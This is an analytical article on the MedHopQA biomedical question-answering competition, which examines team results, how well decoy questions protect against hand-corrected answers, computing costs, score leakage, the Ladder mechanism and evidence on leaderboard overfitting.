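In the third run, the team kept the second run's answers and only looked up Wikipedia's name for each one. String match rose by 2.8 percentage points, or 28 questions, while concept match rose by just 0.4 points. The answers matched the key's wording more often, as expected when the questions come from Wikipedia, but were hardly more accurate medically.

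Abdel-Salam and colleagues, competing as CaresAI, had the opposite experience. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on medical questions from other datasets. It got about half of the development questions right by string match, but only about 20% of the real test in its best official run. Two other versions scored zero. The team attributes much of the drop to formatting. Where the answer key had "Chromosome 2", for example, the model might write "2", "Chr.2" or "Chromosome 2p13", which adds the position on the chromosome.

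After the team changed its prompt and added a step to clean up the answers, the same approach reached 49% in an unofficial test. Differences this large make string match a poor measure of how much medicine a system knows, at least for teams that have not adapted to the format. Concept match helps a little, but CaresAI's best official run still scored only 31% on it.

### What 13 teams achieved

The highest scores in the official round were 87.3% on string match and 89.3% on concept match. The organisers' zero-shot baseline, a model that answers from a simple prompt without worked examples or a search, scored 60.2% and 67.4%. The two measures differed by about seven points for the baseline and two points for the top scores, so the best teams had solved most of the formatting problem as well as finding more of the right answers.

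Taktashov and colleagues reproduce the official ranking by string match.

| Team | String match | Percentage points above or below the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DMIS Lab | 87.3% | +28.2 |
| UETQuintet | 83.8% | +24.7 |
| Insilicom | 80.0% | +20.9 |
| PreceptorAI | 73.4% | +14.3 |
| Fluxion | 68.1% | +9.0 |
| CLaC | 67.6% | +8.5 |
| Nckuiirlab | 66.9% | +7.8 |
| *Baseline (GPT-4o)* | *59.1%* | *0* |
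| Biojay | 45.8% | −13.3 |
| Orekhovichi | 43.9% | −15.2 |
| LasigeBioTM | 28.3% | −30.8 |
| LaosFun | 26.1% | −33.0 |
| BioHop | 20.7% | −38.4 |
| CaresAI | 18.6% | −40.5 |

The baseline is 59.1% in this ranking and 60.2% in the organisers' overview, a difference of 11 questions. UETQuintet's best run is 83.8% in the ranking and 84.0% in the team's own paper. The organisers may have rerun the baseline or changed the list of accepted synonyms between publications. Either way, the order would not change, because no team scored between the two baseline figures.

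Six of the 13 teams did worse than a plain prompt to GPT-4o. The reason is fairly clear for two of them. CaresAI used an 8-billion-parameter model and had trouble with the format. Orekhovichi, the team of Taktashov and colleagues, wanted a system that could run on a single consumer graphics card. Their improved version, MedHopper, uses a 7-billion-parameter model and reached 55.0% after the competition, still below the baseline. The team points out that MedHopper costs nothing per question and gives the same answers every time, which a ranking by accuracy does not reward.

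The two leading teams relied on commercial models. DMIS Lab produced three candidate answers to each question. For the first, GPT-4o wrote an imaginary passage containing the answer, and the system used it to search Wikipedia for real passages. For the second, OpenAI's o3 wrote out a line of reasoning, which served as the search text. The third came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web access. o3 then compared the candidates and picked one, or gave its own answer if none seemed right.

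HalluScoring's rules would therefore have excluded the winner and the runner-up. PreceptorAI, apparently the same team that submitted the only working system to ClinIQLink, came fourth.

The ranking also supports the organisers' view that looking things up made the difference. So do DMIS Lab's tests on the development questions, in which GPT-4o improved from 60% to 76% when the team gave it 16 passages from Wikipedia. But search alone does not make a system good. Orekhovichi also searched Wikipedia, with a much smaller model, and came ninth, in the lower half of the table.

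### What to publish afterwards

When a competition ends, the organisers have to decide how much to reveal about the scored questions. If they publish the questions and their gold answers, anyone can check the ranking and study the errors, but the test is then of little use for future systems. If they publish only the list of scored questions, the answers stay secret but the decoys no longer protect the test, since a team would need to look up only 1,000 answers instead of 10,000. They could also release the answers to a hundred or so scored questions and keep the rest secret, which would leave a smaller test for future use.

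The MedHopQA organisers kept the answers secret and left the leaderboard open. They received 48 official runs and 19 more in an unofficial round, and they invite other researchers to keep using the 1,000 pairs. Because the answers are still secret, newcomers answer the full pool and upload the file, as the original teams did. Taktashov and colleagues, for example, submitted 14 versions of MedHopper to find out which of its parts were useful.

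One part of MedHopper re-sorts the search results so that the most relevant passages come first. When the team switched it off, string match on the test fell from 55% to 52%. The team couldn't check whether the right passage was now missing from the results, because the test's gold answers were secret. It had gold answers only for the 45 development questions, where the right passage turned up among the top 20 equally often with and without re-sorting. The team concluded that 45 questions were too few to show a small difference.

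### How common are decoys?

MedHopQA is the main documented case of a language-model competition in 2025 and 2026 that added decoy questions to its test. The organisers of ClinIQLink, HalluScoring, ARC Prize and AIMO 3 ran the teams' programs themselves, so they did not need decoys.

Other organisers restrict how often teams can submit. In the first task of CHIP 2026, a competition in which systems identified patients' symptoms and other traits in medical papers, teams could submit up to five runs a day in the first phase and three in the second. According to *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026), 455 teams registered, and the organisers received 189 valid submissions in the first phase and 103 in the second. Daily limits slow teams that tune their systems to the returned scores, but they don't prevent anyone from answering by hand.

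Competitions that use decoys would be hard to count because organisers don't have to announce them. A count could easily miss MedHopQA, whose call for participation promised 1,000 question-answer pairs and didn't mention the other 9,000 questions.

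## How much protection do decoys give, and who pays for it?

Decoys reduce what a team gains by looking up answers by hand, since most of the answers it corrects don't count toward its score, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

The gain is easy to estimate. Suppose the pool has *N* questions, *S* of them scored, and the team's system gets a fraction *e* of them wrong. The team checks *k* answers at random and corrects every mistake. On average, *k·S/N* of the checked answers belong to scored questions, and *k·S·e/N* of those were wrong. The score is the number of correct answers divided by *S*, so it rises by

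*(k·S·e/N) ÷ S = k·e/N*

If a system gets 30% of its answers wrong, a team that checks 500 answers will find about 150 mistakes. In a pool of 10,000 questions with 1,000 scored, as in MedHopQA, only about 15 of those mistakes are on scored questions, so correcting all 150 raises the score by 1.5 percentage points. If the organisers had released only the 1,000 scored questions, all 150 corrections would count and the score would rise by 15 points.

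*S* drops out of the formula, so the protection depends on how many questions the organisers release and would be just as strong if they scored all 10,000. The advantage of decoys is that nobody has to establish gold answers for the other 9,000.

### What a week of checking could buy

Checking 500 answers at five minutes each takes about 42 hours. In MedHopQA's official ranking, only Fluxion, CLaC and Nckuiirlab were close enough for a gain of 1.5 points to change their order.

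UETQuintet, in second place, was 3.5 points behind DMIS Lab and got about 16% of the questions wrong. To catch up, it would have had to check about 2,160 answers, which is 180 hours of work. Without decoys, it would have needed only 216 checks, which one person could do in a weekend. But CLaC was only half a point behind Fluxion and could have closed that gap with about 154 checks, or 13 hours of work, even with decoys. A team of four working a full week could check 1,920 answers, which would raise the score of a system with a 30% error rate by almost six points.

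The formula assumes the person checking is always right, so it overestimates the gain. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) cites a benchmark in which two physicians looked for errors in 569 clinical notes. They agreed only moderately, with an accuracy of 69% on whether a note contained an error. Finding a gene's chromosome on Wikipedia is easier, but a person can still misread a page or choose a wording that doesn't match the answer key.

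The assumption that the team picks answers at random has the opposite effect, because a sensible cheat would check the answers most likely to be wrong. Taktashov and colleagues compared the answers that 14 versions of MedHopper gave to the same questions. Many answers were correct where the versions agreed, and many were wrong where they disagreed. If a team used disagreement to find 500 answers of which 60% were wrong, its gain would double to three points, though nine out of ten corrections would still be to decoy questions.

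Decoys also hinder honest error analysis, which is one purpose of a shared task. *Evaluating Advanced Prompting on Gemini Flash for Multi-Hop Biomedical QA* (Bajaber and Alliheedi, 2025) describes a system that scored 84% on the development questions and 68% on the test. The team wanted to know how many of the lost points came from wrong facts and how many from bad formatting, but considered a manual check infeasible with a pool of 10,000 questions.

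### When a team can recognise the decoys

This protection depends on decoys looking like scored questions. Suppose a team builds a classifier that flags 90% of the scored questions and 10% of the decoys. It flags 900 of each, so half of the flagged questions are scored and the effective pool ratio falls from 10 to 2. If the team checks 500 of the flagged questions, 250 are scored and about 75 of those answers are wrong. Correcting them gains 7.5 points, compared with 1.5 without the classifier.

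More generally, if the pool ratio is *R* and the classifier flags a fraction *t* of the scored questions and *f* of the decoys, the effective ratio is

*1 + (f/t) × (R − 1)*

A poor classifier does limited damage. One that flags 60% of the scored questions and 40% of the decoys lowers the ratio of decoys to scored questions from 10 to 7 among the questions it flags, and 500 checks are then worth 2.1 points.

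A classifier could use several differences between scored questions and decoys. The simplest is length, since the people who write the scored questions might tend to add a sentence of explanation. Topic can be just as useful. In a random sample of 100 test questions, Taktashov and colleagues found that 47 concerned rare diseases. If half of the scored questions but only 10% of the decoys were about rare diseases, a team could discard all the other questions without any machine learning and be left with 500 scored questions and 900 decoys.

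A question's source can also help identify it as a decoy. MedHopQA's writers combined two Wikipedia pages, so a decoy based on a single page may need only one step of reasoning. Programs can detect this kind of difference. Nguyen and colleagues labelled 453 questions by hand as either direct or sequential (needing one step after another) and trained a small classifier on them, which was right 89% of the time. Thapa, Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, trained a classifier to separate questions that need reasoning from those that need only recall. They applied it to 11 biomedical benchmarks, and it put just under a third of the questions in the reasoning group. Neither classifier was built to detect decoys, so these results show only that such a difference would be hard to hide if it existed.

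The remaining signs of a decoy are its style and quality. A language model writing decoys may begin too many of them with the same phrase. A team could spot a vague decoy when its system gives a different answer each time, though answers to hard scored questions can vary too.

A team may not need labelled examples to tell the real questions from the decoys. If a program that groups similar texts split the pool into clusters of 9,000 and 1,000, the team would suspect that the smaller one held the real questions. The development questions would confirm this if they resembled that cluster.

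Published papers could also reveal which questions are scored. Taktashov and colleagues describe how MedHopper sorted exactly 1,000 test questions. They list ten by number and mark the answers as correct or incorrect. The gold answers are secret, so it is unclear where these marks came from, though the team may have looked up the answers. If the ten questions are scored, revealing them does little harm, but longer lists from a few papers would make a good training set for a classifier that separates scored questions from decoys.

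### Testing the pool before release

Organisers can find most of these problems before release by training their own classifier to tell scored questions from decoys. They could take the 1,000 scored questions and 1,000 random decoys, train the classifier on 80% of them and test it on the rest, repeating this five times so that each question is tested once. Equal numbers matter because a program that called every question in the full pool a decoy would be 90% accurate. On the 2,000 sampled questions, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a result of 53% or more suggests a real difference between scored questions and decoys.

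However, average accuracy can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the classifier flags 20% of the scored questions but only 0.5% of the decoys. Its accuracy on the balanced set would be about 60%, which looks harmless, but in the full pool it would flag 200 scored questions and only 45 decoys. A team that checked those 245 answers would correct about 60 scored ones and gain six points for 20 hours' work. Organisers should therefore also count how many of the questions the classifier rates most likely to be scored really are.

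If the classifier succeeds, the organisers can identify the features it used, replace the decoys that were easiest to spot and run the test again. They could also show a language model the development questions and ask it to pick similar ones from the pool, since a team might do the same. If these attacks fail, the organisers can rule out the easy ones, though a cleverer attack might still work. It is unclear whether MedHopQA's organisers ran a check like this.

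The check also helps organisers choose among the three cheap sources of decoys.

| Source of decoys | Main advantage | What might give them away | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the organisers rejected | Same writers and style | Ambiguity, missing answers, too few steps | Use drafts rejected for harmless reasons, such as a repeated topic |
| Questions written by a language model | Almost unlimited supply | Uniform phrasing and length, well-known topics | Match the lengths and topics of the scored questions |
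| Retired questions from earlier rounds | Same rules, already checked | Copies online, out-of-date facts | Use only questions that were never published |

Rejected drafts look like the best decoys, but they are scarce. If writers discard one draft in three, they produce 500 rejects while writing 1,000 good questions, far short of 9,000 decoys. Retired questions can be plentiful, as in BioASQ, but published ones are easy to find. Reusing a public pool of decoys also makes them easy to identify. If MedHopQA's organisers hid 1,000 new questions among the old decoys next year, anyone could find the new ones in seconds by comparing the two files.

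So only machine-written questions could easily fill most of a large pool. Organisers could make the styles more alike by having the same model rephrase the scored questions, but then someone has to check that each gold answer still fits. Mixing all three sources might help a little, because no single feature would identify every decoy. The scored questions would still differ from the mixture if they alone had been carefully edited.

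### Letting a program do the checking

*MedHopQA* lists reducing "leaderboard gaming" as one purpose of its decoys. But decoys only make cheating laborious if a person has to do the work. A language model can review the whole pool, so that *k* equals *N*. If it corrects every mistake, the formula gives a gain of *e*, however many decoys there are.

Real reviewers are less reliable. If a model corrects a third of the wrong answers and makes 2% of the right ones wrong, a system with a 30% error rate gains 8.6 percentage points in accuracy, whether the pool has 1,000 questions or 10,000. The review can also be quick. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, the study of clinical notes, reports an average of 1.6 seconds per case when the model could look at retrieved examples, and about $100 in model fees for the full evaluation. At that speed, reviewing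 10,000 answers would take less than four and a half hours, while a person spending five minutes on each would need 833 hours.

This kind of review is acceptable in a competition that allows any model, because it is part of the system and would work equally well on new questions. A person's corrections improve only the uploaded file. A large pool may even encourage teams to build better systems. *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA* reports that in DMIS Lab's first experiments, people had to find the failed questions and rerun them with another method. The team called this a bottleneck and replaced it with the model that chooses among the three candidate answers.

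Automatic review doesn't always help, though. When DMIS Lab repeated its experiments in 2026 with newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 87% with one search method and no review. When Gemini instead produced three candidates per question and chose among them, the score fell to 84%. Gemini relied too heavily on one of its own answers. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 choosing, the score returned to 87%.

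It is not always clear which work is permitted. If someone reads 50 test answers, notices "Chr.2" and adds a rule that changes it to "Chromosome 2" everywhere, the rule is part of the system, although the team has used the test to improve it. If the same person edits three answers in the file, they are correcting by hand. Nguyen and colleagues used a stronger model for a subset of questions in their fifth run. A program might choose such a subset by how uncertain the first model was, which would be ordinary automation. A person who picked out the answers that looked wrong would be doing part of the system's job. Both methods could produce the same file, so competitions need a rule about whether a person or only a program may choose the questions.

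Decoys don't stop a team from secretly using a forbidden program. HalluScoring could enforce its limit on model size because the organisers ran the teams' notebooks. If they had accepted only answers, a team could have sent every question to a large commercial model. Adding enough decoys to make the question set ten times larger would have raised that team's bill tenfold, but the bill might still have been modest.

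Correcting answers by hand also helps less as systems improve. A team whose system gets 13% of its answers wrong gains only 0.65 points from checking 500 answers at random. The case for a large pool was stronger when people could answer many questions that programs could not, as with Kaggle's photographs in 2013. There is still some reason to use one where a careful person can beat the best model the rules allow.

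### Ten times the computing

Every team has to answer the decoys as well as the real questions. At 30 seconds per question, the decoys increase the total for 48 runs from 400 machine-hours to 4,000, and the time per run from eight hours to 83. Organisers who can run every system themselves need only the 400 hours, because they can keep the questions secret and so need no decoys. If they ask participants to submit answers instead, the participants have to supply those 400 hours and another 3,600 for the decoys.

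The assumed 30 seconds per question could be far too high or far too low. Abdel-Salam and colleagues, who entered as CaresAI, used two RTX 3080 Ti gaming graphics cards. Training took about a day and answering took one to four hours, or about a second per question if that covers the whole pool. The biomedical system in *GeneGenie*, which plans its own searches and calls outside tools, took 3.3 seconds per question with GPT-4o and 15 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more elaborate system in *StepChain GraphRAG* (2025), which splits questions into steps and builds a network of facts as it goes, took about 80 seconds with GPT-4o, and 94 with Llama 3.3 70B on the team's own two graphics cards.

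| System | Seconds per question | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaresAI | 0.4 to 1.4 | 6 to 24 minutes | 1 to 4 hours |
| *GeneGenie* with GPT-4o | 3.3 | 56 minutes | 9 hours |
| *GeneGenie* with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 4 hours | 42 hours |
| Assumed average | 30 | 8 hours | 83 hours |
| *StepChain GraphRAG* with Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 26 hours | 261 hours |

These times are for running the questions one at a time. A team that rents a commercial model can send many questions at once and finish sooner, but it pays the same fee.

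DMIS Lab's winning system made at least six calls to commercial models for each question, or 60,000 for the pool, of which 54,000 were for decoys. In each of two calls, GPT-4o received 200 passages of up to 100 words, which comes to as many as 40,000 words per question and 400 million for one run. For every dollar that a provider charges per million words of input, the decoys add as much as $360 to the cost of a run, not counting the other calls or anything the models write. The team lists cost and delay among the system's limitations. Searching Wikipedia added little to either, since an ordinary keyword search for all 10,000 questions took 21 minutes and needed no graphics card.

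Taktashov and colleagues paid no fees, because MedHopper runs on a single RTX 5080, another gaming card. Extra questions still took electricity and time. MedHopper may make up to three hops and three attempts to repair a failed search before it answers. If each question took 30 seconds on average, one version would need three and a half days to answer the whole pool. All 14 versions that the team tested would need about 49 days, or about five days without the decoys.

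A well-funded team therefore spends more money, while a team with one graphics card has to wait longer and may run out of time before the deadline. Both have a reason to keep their systems simple. Bajaber and Alliheedi made one call per question to a fast, inexpensive model. UETQuintet used the smaller models GPT-4o mini and o3-mini for most of its work and gave them at most 300 tokens (roughly 225 words) of Wikipedia text at each step, plus short extracts from a search engine. These choices may have been good engineering rather than attempts to save money, but trying a stronger model on every question would have cost a tenth as much without decoys.

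Badly disguised decoys would also make the burden unequal in another way. With the classifier that flags 1,800 questions, a team could run its best system on those and answer the rest with a cheap model. This would cut its spending on the best system by 82% and risk mistakes from the cheap model on only 100 scored questions.

### Choosing the size of the pool

This extra computing does not make the ranking more precise. If a system gets 70% of 1,000 scored questions right, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, no matter how many unscored questions it also answers. It would fall to 0.5 if the organisers scored the whole pool.

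MedHopQA's narrow gaps are well within this uncertainty. Fluxion's half-point lead over CLaC is five questions. If there were 200 questions that only one of the two systems got right, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 14. Their order is therefore weak evidence that Fluxion is the better system, even if neither team edited any answers by hand.

For the same reason, organisers gain little by making the pool very large.

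| Pool size, with 1,000 scored | Gain from 500 random checks | Computing for 48 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 points | 400 hours |
| 2,000 | 7.5 points | 800 hours |
| 5,000 | 3 points | 2,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 4,000 hours |
| 20,000 | 0.75 points | 8,000 hours |

The first 1,000 decoys remove 7.5 points of the possible gain from cheating and take the teams 400 hours. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 questions removes less than one more point and takes another 4,000 hours. MedHopQA's pool ratio of 10 reduces the gain from a week of cheating to about one standard error, so it is a reasonable point to stop adding decoys. A ratio of 5 would be easier to justify if teams use slow or expensive systems, or have only a few days to look up answers.

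Organisers with money left for expert writers could also turn decoys into scored questions. Establishing gold answers for another 1,000 questions in the same pool would reduce the standard error from 1.4 points to 1.0, without giving teams extra work or letting a cheat gain more than before.

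## What can teams learn from their scores?

Each time a team uploads a run and gets a score back, it learns something about the test. A large question pool makes it slow to check answers by hand, but it doesn't limit what teams learn from their scores. Teams can use this information to fit their systems to the test, which is called adaptive overfitting. Its size is the gap between a system's score on the test and its accuracy on fresh questions of the same kind.

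With decoys in the pool, a score depends on both the gold answers and the list of questions that count, which are both secret. If a team changes some answers and the score changes, at least one of those questions must count. If the score stays the same, the questions may all be decoys, or gains and losses may have cancelled out. Decoys therefore make the feedback harder to interpret, but a team that worked out the list would have only 1,000 answers left to check.

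### How many scores would reveal the list?

Information theory sets a minimum on the number of submissions a team needs to identify every scored question. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. There are so many ways to choose 1,000 questions out of 10,000 that identifying the right one takes about 4,680 bits. A score on 1,000 questions can take only 1,001 values, so it provides at most log₂ 1,001, or just under 10 bits. A team would therefore need at least 470 submissions. Five submissions provide at most 50 bits, about 1% of what it needs.

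In practice it would need more than 470. A score carries 10 bits only if all 1,001 values are equally likely, but a team usually has a fair idea of how well its system works. If it expects 85% and is unsure only because of sampling error, the score gives it about 5.5 bits. Some of those bits are about the gold answers, not the list.

Partial knowledge of which questions are scored takes much less feedback to acquire than full knowledge. The same arithmetic gives the least feedback that could produce lists as good as those from the previous section's two classifiers, which separate scored questions from decoys.

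| What the team's list contains | Bits needed | Minimum number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| All scored questions and no decoys | 4,680 | 470 |
| 90% of scored questions, 10% of decoys | 2,110 | 212 |
| 60% of scored questions, 40% of decoys | 105 | 11 |

Five scores are too few even for the poorest of these lists, which would be of little use to a cheat anyway. A cap of about five runs therefore protects the list well against anything a team could learn from scores alone. (A clue in the wording of the questions costs no submissions at all.)

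A team can benefit from its scores without knowing the list, however. Choosing the best of five runs takes only log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and the chosen run's score will tend to be a little too high. The number of bits also limits how far this can go. With *b* bits of feedback, a team can end up with at most 2ᵇ different final files. For a file fixed in advance, the probability that its score on *n* questions exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²*n*), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Adding this up over all the possible files gives a limit that holds with 95% probability:

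*excess ≤ √((b·ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2n)*

Before its fifth run, a team has seen four scores, or 40 bits of information. With 1,000 scored questions, this limits the excess to at most about 12 percentage points. The limit is very loose because it covers every possible strategy, including ones that nobody knows how to carry out.

### More numbers and more accounts

Both limits depend on how many numbers a team receives. MedHopQA scored each run by string match and by concept match, which doubles the maximum to 20 bits per run if teams see both. The true increase is smaller because the two scores mostly rise and fall together.

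Detailed feedback on a small test reveals much more. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) includes an example of the feedback participants received after one submission in the development phase. The feedback gave the number of scenarios, out of 11, that met each of several criteria, such as "clarity and justification". Each count carries up to 3.6 bits of information, and 11 bits are enough to record exactly which scenarios passed. This much detail is reasonable in a development phase, when organisers want teams to learn, but would be a poor choice for a final test.

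A team can get more scores than the rules allow by opening extra accounts. The best-known case concerns ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Its test server accepted two submissions a week from each team. In June 2015, the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in less than six months, when the rule allowed about 48 submissions. Baidu had recently reported an error rate of 4.58%, slightly better than Google's 4.82%. The organisers asked the team not to submit for 12 months, and Baidu apologised. It is not known how much of Baidu's 0.24-point lead came from the extra submissions.

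### What organisers can hold back

The simplest defence is a cap on submissions, but it has to cover the whole competition. A limit of five a day, like the one in the first phase of CHIP 2026, allows 150 submissions over 30 days. On a test of 1,000 questions, teams could learn up to 1,500 bits of information about the answers from that many scores.

Organisers can also withhold all scores until the test is over. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that did this, in which systems had to detect propaganda techniques in news articles. In the first phase, teams could submit as often as they liked on a development set of 75 articles and follow a live leaderboard. The organisers then released 90 new articles and gave teams a few days to submit their answers. They could submit several times but received no feedback, and only the last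 submission counted.

On the task of finding propaganda passages, the team that led the development leaderboard came 25th on the test, and the team that had been second came 18th. The leader's score fell from 53.4 to 36.2, while the eventual winner's rose from 50.1 to 51.6. Da San Martino and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason. The share of the propaganda text that the former leader found fell from 81% in the development set to 29% in the test set. A drop that large could also mean that the team submitted a very different version of its system.

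Without feedback, teams can also miss formatting mistakes. This would have mattered in MedHopQA, where two of CaresAI's versions scored zero. A development set with its own leaderboard solves the problem if it is large enough, but MedHopQA had only 45 development questions.

A compromise is to divide the scored questions into a public part, whose score teams see at once, and a private part, which decides the ranking. The Netflix Prize did this, and it is standard on Kaggle. Until the deadline, teams can't distinguish private questions from decoys, because changing an answer to either doesn't affect the score they see. The CIFAR-10 contest had 290,000 decoy photographs and used only 300 of its 10,000 scored images for the public leaderboard.

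Splitting the questions between a public and a private score makes both scores less precise. If MedHopQA's organisers had used 300 questions for the public score and the other 700 for the private one, a system with 85% accuracy would have had a standard error of 2.1 points on the public score and 1.3 on the private one, compared with 1.1 on all 1,000 questions.

Rounding the scores is easier but reduces leakage less. A score rounded to the nearest percentage point can take 101 values, so it can still reveal up to 6.7 bits, two-thirds of the maximum. Rounding to the nearest five points lowers this to 4.4 bits, but DMIS Lab and UETQuintet, first and second in MedHopQA, would then both have been shown at 85%.

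### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a rule that limits feedback without limiting submissions. The organisers choose a step size, such as one percentage point. The scoring program compares each submission's score with the team's best published score. If the new score is higher by more than one step, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

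A published score can only go up, and with a step of one point it can rise at most about 100 times. A team therefore learns from most submissions only that they were not clearly better. This hides small random differences that the team could otherwise collect one by one.

Blum and Hardt prove that this works whatever a team does. With *n* scored questions and *k* submissions, and a suitable step size, the published score is very likely to differ from the true accuracy of the team's best system by no more than a constant times

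*(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)*

The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When organisers publish every score, the worst-case error grows with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many submissions can make the error ten times as large.

The Ladder's guarantee is of little use for a competition like MedHopQA. With 1,000 questions and five submissions, the full formula limits the error to about 28 points, even with the best choice of step. The simple count of bits gave a lower limit, 12 points, for a team that sees every score. The Ladder is useful when teams can submit hundreds or thousands of times, but a cap works better when they can submit only five times.

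A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step automatically. When answers are marked right or wrong, the new run must lead by more than the square root of the number of questions that exactly one of the two runs got right. If there are 100 such questions, the new run needs a lead of more than 10. UETQuintet's fifth run got 11 more questions right than its fourth, so the Ladder would have published the new score only if the runs differed on no more than about 120 questions.

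When Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed. They also tested whether the top submission on the public leaderboard was better than the next nine. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that it differed significantly from only two of them.

The Ladder has two drawbacks. It tracks each team separately, so it treats a team with several accounts as several teams. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also hides results that honest researchers want. For example, MedHopper's developers learned from MedHopQA's open leaderboard that switching off one component lowered their score from 55% to 52%, but the Ladder would have returned 55% both times.

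### How much overfitting happens in practice?

The bounds describe the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined what happened in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle scored every submission on both the public and the private questions but showed teams only the public score during the contest. If teams had overfitted, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

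Submissions mostly were not overfitted, even though some competitions had received tens of thousands of them. In the 34 competitions that measured plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was usually within two points, and it was about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but these had very small test sets or had not divided the questions at random. Among the top 10% of submissions, which were the most likely to be overfitted, the gap was still typically below one point.

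Roelofs and colleagues found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions, so they don't rule out mild overfitting. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, ten times as many as MedHopQA scored. Their study covers only classification tasks on one platform, and it predates competitions between language models.

The researchers also question whether limiting the reuse of a test makes results more reliable, but their study can't settle this because Kaggle was already restricting how often teams could submit. Overfitting was small under those limits, and it might be larger without them.

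Other researchers have tried to explain why there is so little overfitting. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggest that competing models are similar, and models that make mostly the same mistakes give a team fewer independent chances to score well by luck. According to Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, overfitting is also harder when each question has many possible answers. This should help MedHopQA, where most questions have open answers, though it should help less with the yes-or-no questions.

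Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 small models on five image and language tasks. For each of eight model designs per task, they tried 30 random combinations of training settings and picked the best, once using separate validation data and once using the test itself. Picking on the test raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on one language task. In 35 of the 40 cases, the increase was smaller than the normal variation between repeated runs.

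Only two of the 40 models changed places when all of them were free to use the test, but 18 overtook at least one competitor when one model at a time could use it. The settings were random and did not build on earlier scores, so a determined team might gain more. Still, the result suggests that organisers should worry more about feedback that only some teams receive than about feedback that everyone receives.

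### Twenty-seven tries at one leaderboard

A dispute about Chatbot Arena centres on unequal feedback. Users of the website put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

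To estimate how much testing several versions can raise a score, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates a company that tests many versions. One passage gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions, while another gives it as about 50 points for 20 versions.

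LMArena, which runs the site, rejected these estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, that any company could test several versions, and that its policy on this had been public since March 2024. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena is defending its own site and several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

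The criticism still holds despite the overlap, because a company that publishes its best score benefits from this kind of random variation. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much uncertainty, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Real differences between versions would raise the top score further, but LMArena can fairly argue that finding a better version is a real improvement.

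LMArena's stronger argument is that new users keep voting, so a lucky score soon falls. In May 2025, it added a rule to its *Leaderboard Policy* that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, its score would be marked "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. By April 2026, the site, now called Arena, was marking the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until it had enough fresh votes (Arena, 2026). Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three versions at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores. Cruz and Aji would allow each team only one entry, which it must commit to before seeing the tasks.

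The MedHopQA test is fixed, so if a run did well because the 1,000 scored questions happened to suit it, its score will stay too high for as long as the leaderboard exists.

### Luck without any leak

Even if no information leaks, the best score is usually a little higher than that system's true accuracy. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that this happens even on a clean test that each model takes only once, because sorting by score favours lucky models as well as good ones. At 85% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. A system whose true accuracy is 85% will score below 83% or above 87% about once in 13 attempts.

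DMIS Lab beat UETQuintet by 87.3% to 83.8%, or 35 questions. Both systems answered the same test, so the uncertainty in that gap depends on how many questions only one of them got right. DMIS Lab made 127 mistakes and UETQuintet 162, so there were at most 289 such questions. With 289, chance alone would typically produce a gap of √289, or 17 questions, about half the actual gap. If the systems shared 80 mistakes, which is plausible because both rely on OpenAI models and Wikipedia, the typical gap would be 11 questions, about a third of the actual one. DMIS Lab's system was therefore probably better on questions of this kind.

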